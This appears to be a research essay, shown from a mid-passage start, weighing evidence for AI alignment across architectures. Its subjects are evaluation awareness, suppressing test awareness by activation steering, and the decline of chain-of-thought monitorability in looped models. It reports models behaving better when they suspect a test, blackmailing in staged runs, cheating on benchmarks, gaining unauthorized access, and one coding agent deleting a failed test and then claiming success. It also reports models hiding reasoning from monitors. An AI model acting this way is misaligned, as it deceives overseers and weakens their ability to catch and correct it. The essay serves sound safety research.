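Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two well-separated regions of the gas. Both regions have the same temperature, so an observer can work it out from either one. Once the observer knows the temperature, they can learn nothing more about the molecules in one region by examining those in the other.

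Bob's explanation also has to account for everything the two regions have in common. The regions share a temperature, so his variables must contain enough information to determine it. He might have no concept of temperature and instead track every molecule in the first region, but Alice could still calculate the temperature from his records.

The same example shows why a condition weaker than redundancy would not be enough. Bob can use X₁ alone or X₂ alone as his latent variable. If Alice wants a guarantee that covers both choices, her variable has to be computable from either part, which is the redundancy condition. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version for cases where the conditions hold only approximately.

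The proof does not refer to transformers. If a human concept is a natural latent over things that people and an AI predict in the same way, then the AI's latent variables contain enough information to recover the concept, whatever the architecture. Interpretability researchers would then have reason to expect to find the concept in a new design.

The guarantee has large gaps. It requires the AI and people to make the same predictions about the relevant observations, so it doesn't cover an AI that predicts them better than people do. The theorem also establishes that a translation exists without showing how to find it, and a simple probe may not be able to compute it. Some sets of observations have no natural latent, and it is much harder to check whether honesty meets the conditions than whether temperature does. An AI can also have a concept of honesty without being honest.

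### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, is about which solutions a learning process favors. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ, which measures how precisely the weights have to be set for a solution to work. Near a solution, the volume of weight settings whose loss (error on the training task) is within a small amount ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε shrinks.

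Suppose two models each have one weight, w. The first has loss w² and the second has loss w⁴, so both do best at w = 0. The first model's loss is at most ε = 0.0001 when w is between −0.01 and 0.01, a range of width 0.02. The second model's loss is that low when w is between −0.1 and 0.1, a range ten times as wide. In general, the widths are 2ε^(1/2) and 2ε^(1/4), and the exponents 1/2 and 1/4 are the coefficients. The second solution is simpler in the sense that its weight can be set less exactly.

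For Bayesian learning from n examples, each type of solution has a score known as its free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ ln n

Here L is the average loss, and a solution's probability is roughly proportional to e^(−F). With few examples, a simple solution can be more probable than a complex one despite a higher loss. As the number of examples grows, the loss matters more, so the learner may switch to a more complex solution that fits better. If two solutions have equal loss, the one whose λ is lower by 1 is about n times as probable, or 10,000 times for 10,000 examples.

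This could replace part of the argument about whether simplicity favors schemers. An aligned model and a schemer may have the same loss. The theory would then favor the one with the smaller coefficient, but researchers don't know which one that is. The theory also describes an idealized Bayesian learner, while real networks learn by gradient descent, which may behave differently.

The theory's successes so far are mathematical results and experiments on fairly simple behavior, such as the grid-world study that extended it to RL. The definition of λ applies to many architectures, but researchers would have to estimate λ again for a new architecture because the loss would depend on the weights differently.

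### Calculating behavior instead of sampling it

The work on heuristic estimators comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded. ARC wants estimates calculated from a network's weights to be at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation.

The idea is easiest to see with a single artificial neuron. Suppose it outputs max(0, 3x₁ + 4x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent random inputs from a standard normal distribution. The weighted sum then also follows a normal distribution, with standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the neuron's average output is

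5 / √(2π) ≈ 1.99

An examiner testing random inputs instead would need about 21,000 of them to reduce the standard error to 1% of that average. The calculation needs only the two weights and the input distribution.

The problem gets harder after the first layer because the inputs to later neurons are no longer normally distributed or independent of one another. The estimator therefore has to approximate and keep its errors from building up. ARC's method does this well enough to beat sampling on wide networks with random weights, but training creates structure that those networks lack.

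Even with a complete solution, an examiner would have to define what to estimate by specifying which outputs count as catastrophic and which inputs the system will receive. If real users or attackers supply different inputs, the estimate can mislead for the same reason that a clean test record can.

### Few tests for real models

None of these three programs has yet given developers a test for whether a frontier model is aligned. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* is skeptical of ARC's approach. It argues that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, intuition and crude tricks, and that researchers are more likely to make deep learning systems safe in the same way.

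Farr and colleagues share the worry about new designs but agree only in part. They think research on current systems has "too much context", because its results are tied to particular designs, but that general theories have "too little context" to make useful predictions without a lot of extra work. Their example of a general theory is the standard way of describing how an algorithm's running time grows with its input. It does not capture the large advantage that graphics chips have over ordinary processors in multiplying matrices, and engineers had to develop special methods to exploit it. They hope to build tools that adapt general ideas to particular systems, but this work is at an early stage.

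A principle can apply to every design and still be poor evidence about any of them. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 1.05 is weak evidence even if the ratio stays the same after a redesign. A probe whose ratio falls from 5 to 2 after the redesign would still be more useful.

Advocates can reply that they never promised tests for today's models. Noether's theorem helped later physicists by narrowing their search, and a theorem about shared concepts might similarly help people interpret an unfamiliar architecture. But if the benefits come later, the programs are hard to judge now, because a principle can look unproductive whether or not it will eventually matter.

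### Have alignment techniques already survived redesigns?

Quintin Pope doubts that new designs will make existing alignment techniques obsolete. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he argues against the idea that AI will at some point become much more capable very quickly while alignment techniques stop working. He lists eight alignment techniques, such as RL from human feedback, and eleven recent advances in capabilities. He does not expect catastrophic interference between any technique and any advance.

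One advance on the list is RETRO, a design that lets a language model look up passages in a large store of text. Pope expects that switching to it would disrupt the settings developers had found for training with human feedback and complicate their analysis. But he thinks ordinary engineering could fix this, and that developers could adapt their behavioral tests without starting over. The people who invented these advances weren't trying to keep them compatible with alignment techniques, so developers who did try might do better still. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope makes the same case for more exotic changes, such as replacing the usual training algorithm with a learned one.

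Pope makes a major exception for methods that depend on a model's internal structure, so he is more skeptical of interpretability. He agrees with Wentworth that image networks and transformers need different interpretability tools. He also thinks a model's values come much more from its training data than from its architecture. If so, arguments based on training would be more likely to hold after a redesign. One reader objected that structure matters a lot in brains, since people with fewer neurons in the amygdala are more likely to behave antisocially.

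The main reply is that the changes on Pope's list were small. Only three of the eleven alter the architecture: RETRO, an extra normalization step that stabilizes training, and Hyena, a replacement for attention. Most of the others make training cheaper or more efficient, for example by storing numbers with fewer digits. None of them lets a model reason internally at length or update its own weights during use. Human feedback training unsurprisingly works with a more compact number format, but this is weak evidence about whether it would work on a system that redesigns itself.

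Critics also distinguish a change in how developers build a model from a change in what the model can do. Training that stops a chatbot from offending people might also run on a system that designs proteins, but not stop it from harming patients. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025) reviews both sides and attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy AI systems will have and how closely people will supervise them. Its conclusion is mostly pessimistic about alignment keeping pace with capabilities.

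A technique can also still run without having the same effect. In the experiments on o3, later checkpoints from a single RL run sided with their grader more than earlier ones did, even though the architecture hadn't changed. This fits Pope's view that training matters more than architecture for a model's values, but it also means a developer can keep the same design and still end up with a differently motivated model.

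Pope's claim about the 88 pairs is a prediction. He urges researchers to test it by picking an alignment technique and a capabilities advance at random and measuring whether the advance makes the technique less effective. Pairs involving larger changes, such as recurrent depth or weight updates during use, would now be more informative.

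## Tests on systems that know they are being tested

When Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, it withheld the full results of three staged scenarios that tempted the model to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Haiku 4.5 had often written that it seemed to be in a test. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic explained that it did not trust the results to represent what the model would do in a similar real situation.

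Advocates of behavioral evidence want to rerun their tests on every new design, which is useful only if a good result still means something when the model recognizes the test. Suppose a misaligned model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test and gives itself away in 90% of the tests it fails to recognize. If it recognizes a fraction a of them, its chance of passing any one test is

a + 0.1 × (1 − a)

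In this example, an aligned model always passes. If the misaligned model never recognizes a test, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 10. If it recognizes half of the tests, the ratio falls to 1 / 0.55, or about 1.8, and if it recognizes 96%, to about 1.04. At 96%, passing 20 tests would raise the combined ratio only to about 2, and only if the model's failures to recognize a test were independent of one another. If the same clue reveals that all 20 are tests, the last 19 passes add no evidence.

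### Counting suspicions, written and unwritten

The easiest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count the transcripts in which a model writes that it may be in a test. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn says Apollo Research first saw this happen spontaneously with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. It has since become common. In June 2026, Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness to near the level of American ones within a few months.

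The measured rate of test awareness depends on what the evaluator counts. An agent that complains about vague instructions may just be careful, and its complaint is a sign of awareness only if it suspects that someone made them vague to see what it would do. The rate is also ambiguous when the auditor can rewind a conversation. If a model mentions a test, and the auditor rewinds and the model doesn't mention one on the second attempt, the rate is 0% for the final branch, 50% averaged over branches, and 100% if a mention in any branch counts.

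A model can also recognize a test without writing that it has done so. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic therefore had an investigator with interpretability tools examine each audit transcript, and a judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the scale, on which a score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect the model's sense of being in a test to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

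The true rate of recognition could be higher than 43%, because a model that recognized a test internally but carried on regardless would score below 6. The score also doesn't show whether recognizing the test made the model's choice better or worse. In a separate pre-release test by UK AISI, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of episodes whether it was being evaluated, but a model can consider the possibility without acting on it. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

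### Did anti-scheming training work, or did the models notice the test?

The best-known attempt to separate these explanations is *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers at Apollo and OpenAI. They looked for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to consult and reason about a written policy against such behavior before acting, then tested them in situations unlike those in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

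The trained models also mentioned tests more often. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, puts the increase for o3 at 2.3% to 4.5%. The training could have made o3 more honest or better at spotting tests of honesty.

An experiment that Apollo cites in its case for deeper access showed that awareness of being tested caused some of o3's good behavior. The model took covert actions more often when researchers edited its reasoning to remove suspicions of a test, and less often when they inserted such suspicions.

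But awareness of being tested probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. Removing the model's written suspicions that it was being tested multiplied covert actions by about 1.8. If the same factor applied after the training, o3's rate would rise from 0.4% to roughly 0.7%, far below the 13% before training. The factor may be larger, however, for a model trained to think about rules on deception, and editing the text doesn't remove suspicions that the model never wrote down.

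Awareness of being tested didn't always affect behavior in the same direction. Before the training, the models sometimes reasoned that they could break an explicit rule because the situation was only a simulation. They did this less often after the training, even though they mentioned tests more often.

### Suppressing the sense of being tested

To reach unwritten suspicions, developers alter activations. They can collect a model's activations on text labeled as a real scenario and on the same text labeled as fiction, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction v that roughly tracks the model's sense that a situation is staged. During the test, they replace each activation h at a chosen layer with

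h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength of the change. If misbehavior becomes more common, the original test probably made the model look better than it is.

Anthropic used this method in the alignment assessment for its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025). Hua writes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that the researchers used both pairs of labeled texts and sparse-autoencoder features related to evaluations, which had become more active during the later stages of training. According to Longterm Wiki, suppression reduced how often the model mentioned a test from 80% to between 0% and 40%, depending on what the researchers suppressed, while misaligned behavior rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%.

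Results for later models varied. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing evaluation awareness made Opus 4.6 modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions but had limited effects elsewhere. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar pattern in that model, with little effect on deception or power-seeking. Even with its awareness suppressed, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without suppression. For Claude Opus 4.7, however, All Things How reports that suppression increased deceptive behavior more than it had in earlier models, and that Anthropic had not fully resolved the question before release.

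In a mid-2026 experiment using a blackmail scenario, researchers removed 28 directions associated with evaluation awareness, according to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*. Mentions of a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs. By the 3/n rule, zero cases in the original 180 runs implied an upper bound of about 1.7% on the blackmail rate. After the removal, the rate was 7%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 12%. The original bound was therefore misleading if the altered model is the better guide to real use.

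That condition is hard to check. Anthropic points out that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how Opus 4.6 recognizes misuse. If so, the model would also wonder this in real use, and suppressing the thought would disable a working safeguard. Large changes to activations can also make a model behave oddly for reasons unrelated to tests, so researchers need to compare the results with those from an equally large change in a random direction.

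The altered model may also still behave better in the test than it would in real use. Mowshowitz notes that steering Opus 4.6 reduced what it wrote about tests but had little effect on its unwritten awareness of them. Hua has worked on models trained to act differently in evaluations. Researchers know how such a model behaves when it thinks a situation is real, so they can check whether suppressing its awareness of being tested brings out that behavior.

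The most recent card to report numbers, for Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, gives the 43% figure for awareness. But cheema finds little or no estimate in it of how awareness changed the model's behavior, so readers can't tell from the 43% how far to discount the audit.

### Awareness can make behavior better or worse

An evaluator can also change what a model believes by telling it something. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that invites cheating, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The odds of cheating fell by a factor of about seven for the newer model and 1.2 for the older one.

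Fable 5.2 also cheated in only about 10% of runs on peralice's wider set of traps, compared with about 30% for the next-best model, Opus 5.5. But when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task with flawed grading, it exploited the flaws. peralice judged that Fable 5.2 lied and overclaimed about as much as Opus 5.5 and had mainly become better at avoiding obvious traps. This was a few days' work on one model, and peralice calls it very tentative.

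In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a different pattern in agents that come across a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models they studied did worse in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved its success rate in opposite directions. For example, a model that thinks the test measures whether it finishes the task might ignore a warning that it would follow in real use.

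The two findings may be compatible. The line that peralice added told Fable 5.2 both that the task was a benchmark and what the benchmark measured. If the model's behavior changes mainly because of what it believes a test is for, a developer needs to know what the model believes, and how often the model recognizes a test is a poor guide to how far off the result is.

A model can also be more dangerous when it believes it is in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

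Being watched differs from being tested, since a developer can also monitor a model in ordinary use. UK AISI's December 2026 report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues), found that behavior sometimes varied with whether a model was monitored. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an account of the report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it. OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote much less reasoning once it told them that a monitor was watching.

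Researchers can compare how a model acts when it is told it is being monitored with how it acts when it is told it isn't, but they have to record it in both cases. If the model suspects that the promise of privacy is false, its behavior will differ less between the two cases than it would outside the experiment. A small difference is therefore weak evidence that monitoring doesn't matter, while a large one is hard to dismiss.

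### A test that needs a look inside

This complicates the claim that behavioral tests work on any architecture. A developer can run the blackmail scenario unchanged on a new design. But if the model behaves well, the developer still needs to know whether it recognized the scenario as a test and what it would have done if it hadn't. The best current evidence on both questions comes from reading and altering the model's activations.

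Like a probe, a direction v is specific to one model, so researchers would have to find and validate it again after a redesign. In a looped transformer, they would also have to choose which pass through the layers to intervene on, and if they removed the model's suspicion that it was being tested on one pass, it might form again on the next. Until they solved problems like these, the developer could run the same test as before but would interpret the results less reliably.

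Counting how often a model writes that it suspects a test may not show how often it recognizes one. Fewer than 1% of Opus 4.7's transcripts in the basic audit mentioned evaluation, yet suppressing its internal awareness of evaluation still increased deception. If a new design does more of its reasoning internally, the model could write about its suspicions less while recognizing tests as often as before, or more often, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the test had improved.

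Changing the prompt doesn't require access to the model's internals, as peralice's experiment shows. But it is much easier to persuade a model that it is in a test than that it isn't, because a capable model has good reason to doubt a claim that the situation is real.

### The case for more realistic tests

Advocates of behavioral evidence reply that developers should fix the tests. Williams and colleagues built simulated deployments from real conversations. Models showed evaluation awareness far less often in these simulations than in traditional tests, and about as often as in real use. A model has few signs of a test to recognize when the prompt is something a user wrote. The method doesn't require activations, so it should work on any architecture that can continue a conversation.

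Their main results cover ChatGPT conversations but exclude business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files. They also simulate only the next reply. Realistic simulation is harder for agents that work for hours with files and other programs, and sabotage by such agents would do the most damage.

Researchers can avoid simulation by studying records of real use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used a model judge to examine 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organization Transluce. In a public dataset, 1.9% of sessions included severe cases of agents weakening oversight without permission, and 1.8% included severe cases of agents overstating their success. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%, so rates from one group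 of users may not generalize to another.

Developers can collect such records on a much larger scale. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that it had monitored internal use and caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. It found no overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception.

These records provide better evidence about ordinary misconduct than a staged murder does, but they become available only after people start using the model, and they provide little evidence about how it would act on rare opportunities. A model that is careful around monitors might also be careful in monitored use. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) considers a misaligned AI that always acts as though it is being tested until it has positive evidence that it is not. It would pass realistic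 tests and also behave well in most real work. Suppressing its sense of being tested might not expose it, because it would still be waiting for a sign of deployment. The paper suggests making real deployments look more like tests, so that such a model is never sure it has been deployed. This might prevent harm, but it would make the model's good behavior even weaker evidence of alignment.

Staged temptations remain disputed, though they are the only practical way to see how a model responds to a rare and dangerous opportunity. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the Mythos 5.1 card, calls keeping them realistic enough to fool such models a losing battle. It also notes that when Anthropic deliberately trained an Opus model to cheat for reward, the model passed the automated alignment assessment with a slightly better overall score than before. Defenders can point to the 13 cases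 of blackmail, which researchers found by combining a staged scenario with suppression. As the security incidents show, a failure in such a scenario is worth investigating even if the model thought it was fictional, but a pass is much weaker evidence unless the evaluator knows whether the model thought the scenario was real.

A forecasting contest could show whether evaluators need access to a model's internals to predict how it will behave in real work. Researchers would take ordinary models and models secretly trained to misbehave only when they judge a situation to be real. One team would use realistic tests alone to predict each model's behavior in closely supervised real work. A second team would use the same tests but could also use the model's internals to detect and suppress its awareness of being tested. If the first team did as well as the second, including on a new architecture,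 behavioral tests could be enough for the kinds of misconduct in the contest. If only the second team identified the models trained to misbehave, evaluators would need new interpretability tools for each new architecture before they could trust its test results.

Existing studies have done parts of this experiment. Hsu and Arnesen compared tests with real use but changed only what they told the models, while Anthropic's suppression results don't include a matching rate from real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, argue that researchers can still study this kind of reasoning directly in current models. The experiment would be harder to run on later models if they stopped writing down their suspicions that they were being tested.

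## Written reasoning when more thinking happens internally

Korbak and colleagues give two separate reasons to trust a model's written reasoning. Some tasks are too long for a model to complete without writing out its reasoning. On shorter tasks, it may still write out its reasoning because it tends to, even though it could manage without.

Written reasoning can help a monitor catch misbehavior, but a transcript that shows no misbehavior is strong evidence that there was none only if the model would have needed to reason in writing to misbehave.

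### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

If each of a transformer's blocks, or layers, counts as one step of reasoning, a model with 40 layers can do at most 40 steps in a row before it produces a token. Results can return to the first layer only as written text, so a 41st step that needs the result of the 40th has to wait for the next pass through the layers. Real layers do more than one step each, but the number of operations in a row is still limited.

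A problem with 200 steps, each depending on the one before, therefore takes at least five trips through the stack, with at least four written tokens to carry results from one trip to the next. Models usually write far more than the minimum, partly because one token holds little information (about 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens).

The way reasoning models are usually trained is another reason to trust their written reasoning. RL typically grades only the final answer, so the model isn't directly rewarded for making its reasoning look innocent. The reasoning can therefore reveal an intention that the model has learned in training to keep out of its answers.

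The argument has gaps even for an ordinary transformer. A model might write out the long, harmless part of a task and do a short, harmful part internally. Some dangerous actions may need little reasoning, and Korbak and colleagues expect this to matter more as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes work. A transcript that shows no harmful reasoning is therefore most informative about harms that take more sequential reasoning than the model can do internally, a limit that depends partly on its architecture.

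### What looping does to the count

Suppose a developer takes the 40-layer model and runs its middle 20 layers four times before each token:

10 + (20 × 4) + 10 = 100 sequential layers

The model has no more weights than before, but it can now do 100 steps in a row instead of 40. It could solve the 200-step problem in two passes, writing one token in between.

| Times the middle 20 layers run | Sequential layers per token | Fewest written tokens between trips on a 200-step problem |
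|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4 |
| 2 | 60 | 3 |
| 4 | 100 | 1 |
| 8 | 180 | 1 |
| 16 | 340 | 0 |

These invented figures are for an ideal model that uses every layer perfectly. A real looped model would probably gain less, because each extra pass reuses the same weights and may do less useful work than new layers would.

Developers have a commercial reason to loop layers, because looping gets more performance out of a smaller model. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a post written the day after the first reports about Astra, quotes an estimate that running a block of layers twice makes a model perform as if it had about 1.38 times as many weights.

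In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Redwood Research builds on work by Brown-Cohen and colleagues to define the count more precisely. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through readable text. For a standard transformer, it is roughly

layers × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17)

where d is the length of the list of numbers at each position, n is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because each basic operation combines only two numbers, so adding up a long list takes several rounds. With d = 8,192 and n = 131,072, each layer adds 86 operations. The 40-layer model has a depth of 3,440, and looping raises it to 8,600. Redwood puts every open model that reasons in text at 17,000 or less.

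A longer answer adds almost nothing to this depth if text is the only link between one token and the next. In designs that pass an internal state from step to step, depth grows with the number of steps. A 40-layer model that took 1,000 such steps would have a depth of 3.44 million. The usual looped transformer starts afresh at each token, except for what attention retrieves from earlier positions, so its depth is limited by the number of loops.

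That limit depends on how the attention works. Some looped designs could save memory by letting different passes share their stored results. If an early pass at one token can read the results of a late pass at a previous token, information can move from late passes to early ones without going through text. A small number of loops per token would then no longer limit the depth of the computation behind a whole answer.

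Looping isn't necessarily more opaque than adding layers. A model with 60 layers that runs them twice has about the same depth as an ordinary model with 120. But making an ordinary model deeper requires training more layers, while a developer may be able to increase the number of loops in a finished model. Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion weights, averaged 32 loops in training and could use 64 afterwards.

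However, larger looped models have used fewer loops. According to a literature summary by Claude Fable, quoted in the post on Astra, Ouro used four and Loopie, the largest at 20 billion weights, used two. Some small models also became unstable when researchers added loops. It is unclear whether hundreds of loops would be worth the computation in a frontier model.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

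*The Information* based its September 2026 report on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", as Hashim reports. According to *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026), former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler wrote that the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts in Kahn's article worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and take it further.

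Jakub Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which answers part of this concern. GPT-4 could do little in one pass, so a model at most twice as deep should still have to write down much of its reasoning. But OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't turn the ratio into a number of layers.

Greenblatt welcomed the disclosure but pointed out that Astra might have a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. He wanted to know whether the model could run much deeper with little or no extra training, whether its unwritten reasoning was well above the previous trend, and whether the design made it natural to make later models much deeper. Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI questioned the value of limits on depth more generally. Experts in circuit complexity, the field that studies what a computation of limited depth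 can do, had told him that a limit has to be very low to rule out much.

TNW (2026) points out that Greenblatt and Pachocki both signed the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues. The paper suggests that developers consider whether to go ahead with a new architecture if its reasoning can't be monitored, and that they explain their decision in the system card if they release the model.

OpenAI came close to confirming the report. Kahn writes that Pachocki and several colleagues said the company had limited its use of looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible, but Pachocki's public statement gives only the total depth. The number of loops is also unconfirmed. The post on Astra gives a guess of three or four, and its author wants to know whether that number can be raised after training. Raschka considers looping a "tiny architectural tweak" that doesn't necessarily obscure a model's reasoning.

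In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI says that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Pachocki expected monitoring to get harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". If that is right, keeping the old architecture would not have prevented the decline in monitorability.

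### Two proxies for monitorability

Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, examined the causes. Its two proxies are how well a model performs without written reasoning and how well it can control what its written reasoning looks like, which is called controllability.

The proxies correspond roughly to the two reasons for trusting written reasoning. A model that can do more without writing has less need to write its reasoning down, and a model with more control over its text may not show its thinking by default.

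| Factor | Effect OpenAI found | What it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining that lowers perplexity | Better reasoning without writing | The need to write |
| Some changes to the architecture | Better reasoning without writing | The need to write |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over written reasoning | The tendency to write openly |
| Training data written by models | Can increase control over written reasoning | The tendency to write openly |

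Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If p is the probability that a model gives to each token that actually comes next, then

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8. Raising that probability to 1/6 would lower the perplexity to 6. Developers have spent years trying to lower this number because models with lower perplexity are generally more capable.

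Getting better at predicting text may reduce a model's need to write out its reasoning. Some text is hard to predict without working something out, such as the answer to a math problem when the page doesn't show the steps. A model that improves at predicting such text may have learned to do more of the work in a single pass. This could happen even in an ordinary transformer with a fixed number of layers, because the model can learn to use those layers better.

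OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect, but takes them together as evidence that models become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. This matters for OpenAI in particular because it treats monitorability as central to its safety cases.

### How much can a model do without writing?

Researchers measure unwritten reasoning by telling a model to answer immediately and checking that it produced no reasoning text. The model's time horizon without written reasoning is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model gets right half the time. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that this horizon had doubled roughly every year before Astra.

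*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's horizon is between 8 minutes and 1 hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. GPT-5.5's horizon on the same task set was 3 minutes. At one doubling a year, going from 3 minutes to 30 would take more than three years. The researchers had earlier forecast that models would reach 30 minutes around the end of the decade.

The estimate for Astra is less certain than those figures suggest. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, leaving too few hard tasks to show where it starts to fail. A direct fit to the short-answer tasks gave a horizon of about 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten hypothetical benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them, which lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes.

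One commenter asked what justified the zeros. The researchers replied that Astra already fails at many shorter puzzles, so they would be surprised if it could do days of work without writing. With more than one imaginary benchmark, their median estimates ranged from 13 minutes to 1 hour. They agree that the assumption is a serious limitation and that they need longer tasks.

The horizon also varies widely by task. On the benchmarks that still gave a usable estimate, it ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle, to 2.6 hours for judging whether another agent was engaged in sabotage. The median was 2 to 3 minutes, although this leaves out the benchmarks that Astra had already mastered. Requiring 80% accuracy instead of 50% lowers the overall horizon from about 19 minutes to 1.5 minutes. GPT-5.5's horizon is uncertain too, with a 95% interval from under 1 minute to 62 minutes.

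The raw scores are firmer evidence of a jump because they don't need the imaginary benchmarks.

| Task, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition math | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| Visual pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and its average score across all 37 was 19.5 percentage points higher. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the researchers gave Astra a different system prompt and took one answer per question instead of eight. They doubt that these differences had much effect.

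Adding 500 meaningless counting tokens to the prompt also raised Astra's math score by about 12 points. In an ordinary transformer, such filler allows more parallel computation but not a longer chain of dependent steps. Even so, the result shows that extra text can help a model think without giving readers any information about its thoughts.

UK AISI had separately estimated Astra's horizon at 30 minutes on math alone. By December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) was reporting a wider pattern from its pre-release tests of frontier models. The models increasingly solved hard problems without visible reasoning, and they were better at controlling what their reasoning showed when asked to. Taylor and colleagues, whose technical report gives the results, say some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they expected.

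Commenters on the Astra estimate disagreed about what a 30-minute horizon means for safety. One thought even four minutes of unwritten planning might be enough to make the model impossible to monitor in the ways that matter. Another thought 15 to 60 minutes was too short for serious long-term planning if developers use good monitors, but found the trend extremely concerning. The horizon can't resolve this disagreement because it is measured on puzzles and exam questions, and nobody has established how much reasoning the worst harms would require.

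### Control over what the text shows

In March 2026, models' control over their written reasoning looked like a minor problem. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes a test with more than 13,000 tasks. Each pairs an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain word. The frontier models tested followed the instruction in between 0.1% and 15.4% of attempts. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it.

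Six months later, according to Forkast's account of Astra's system card, the score had risen from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra. Following an instruction about lowercase letters is very different from concealing a goal, and OpenAI presents the test only as an early warning. A high score means that a model has some control over its written reasoning, so whether the text shows what the model thinks depends partly on how the model uses that control.

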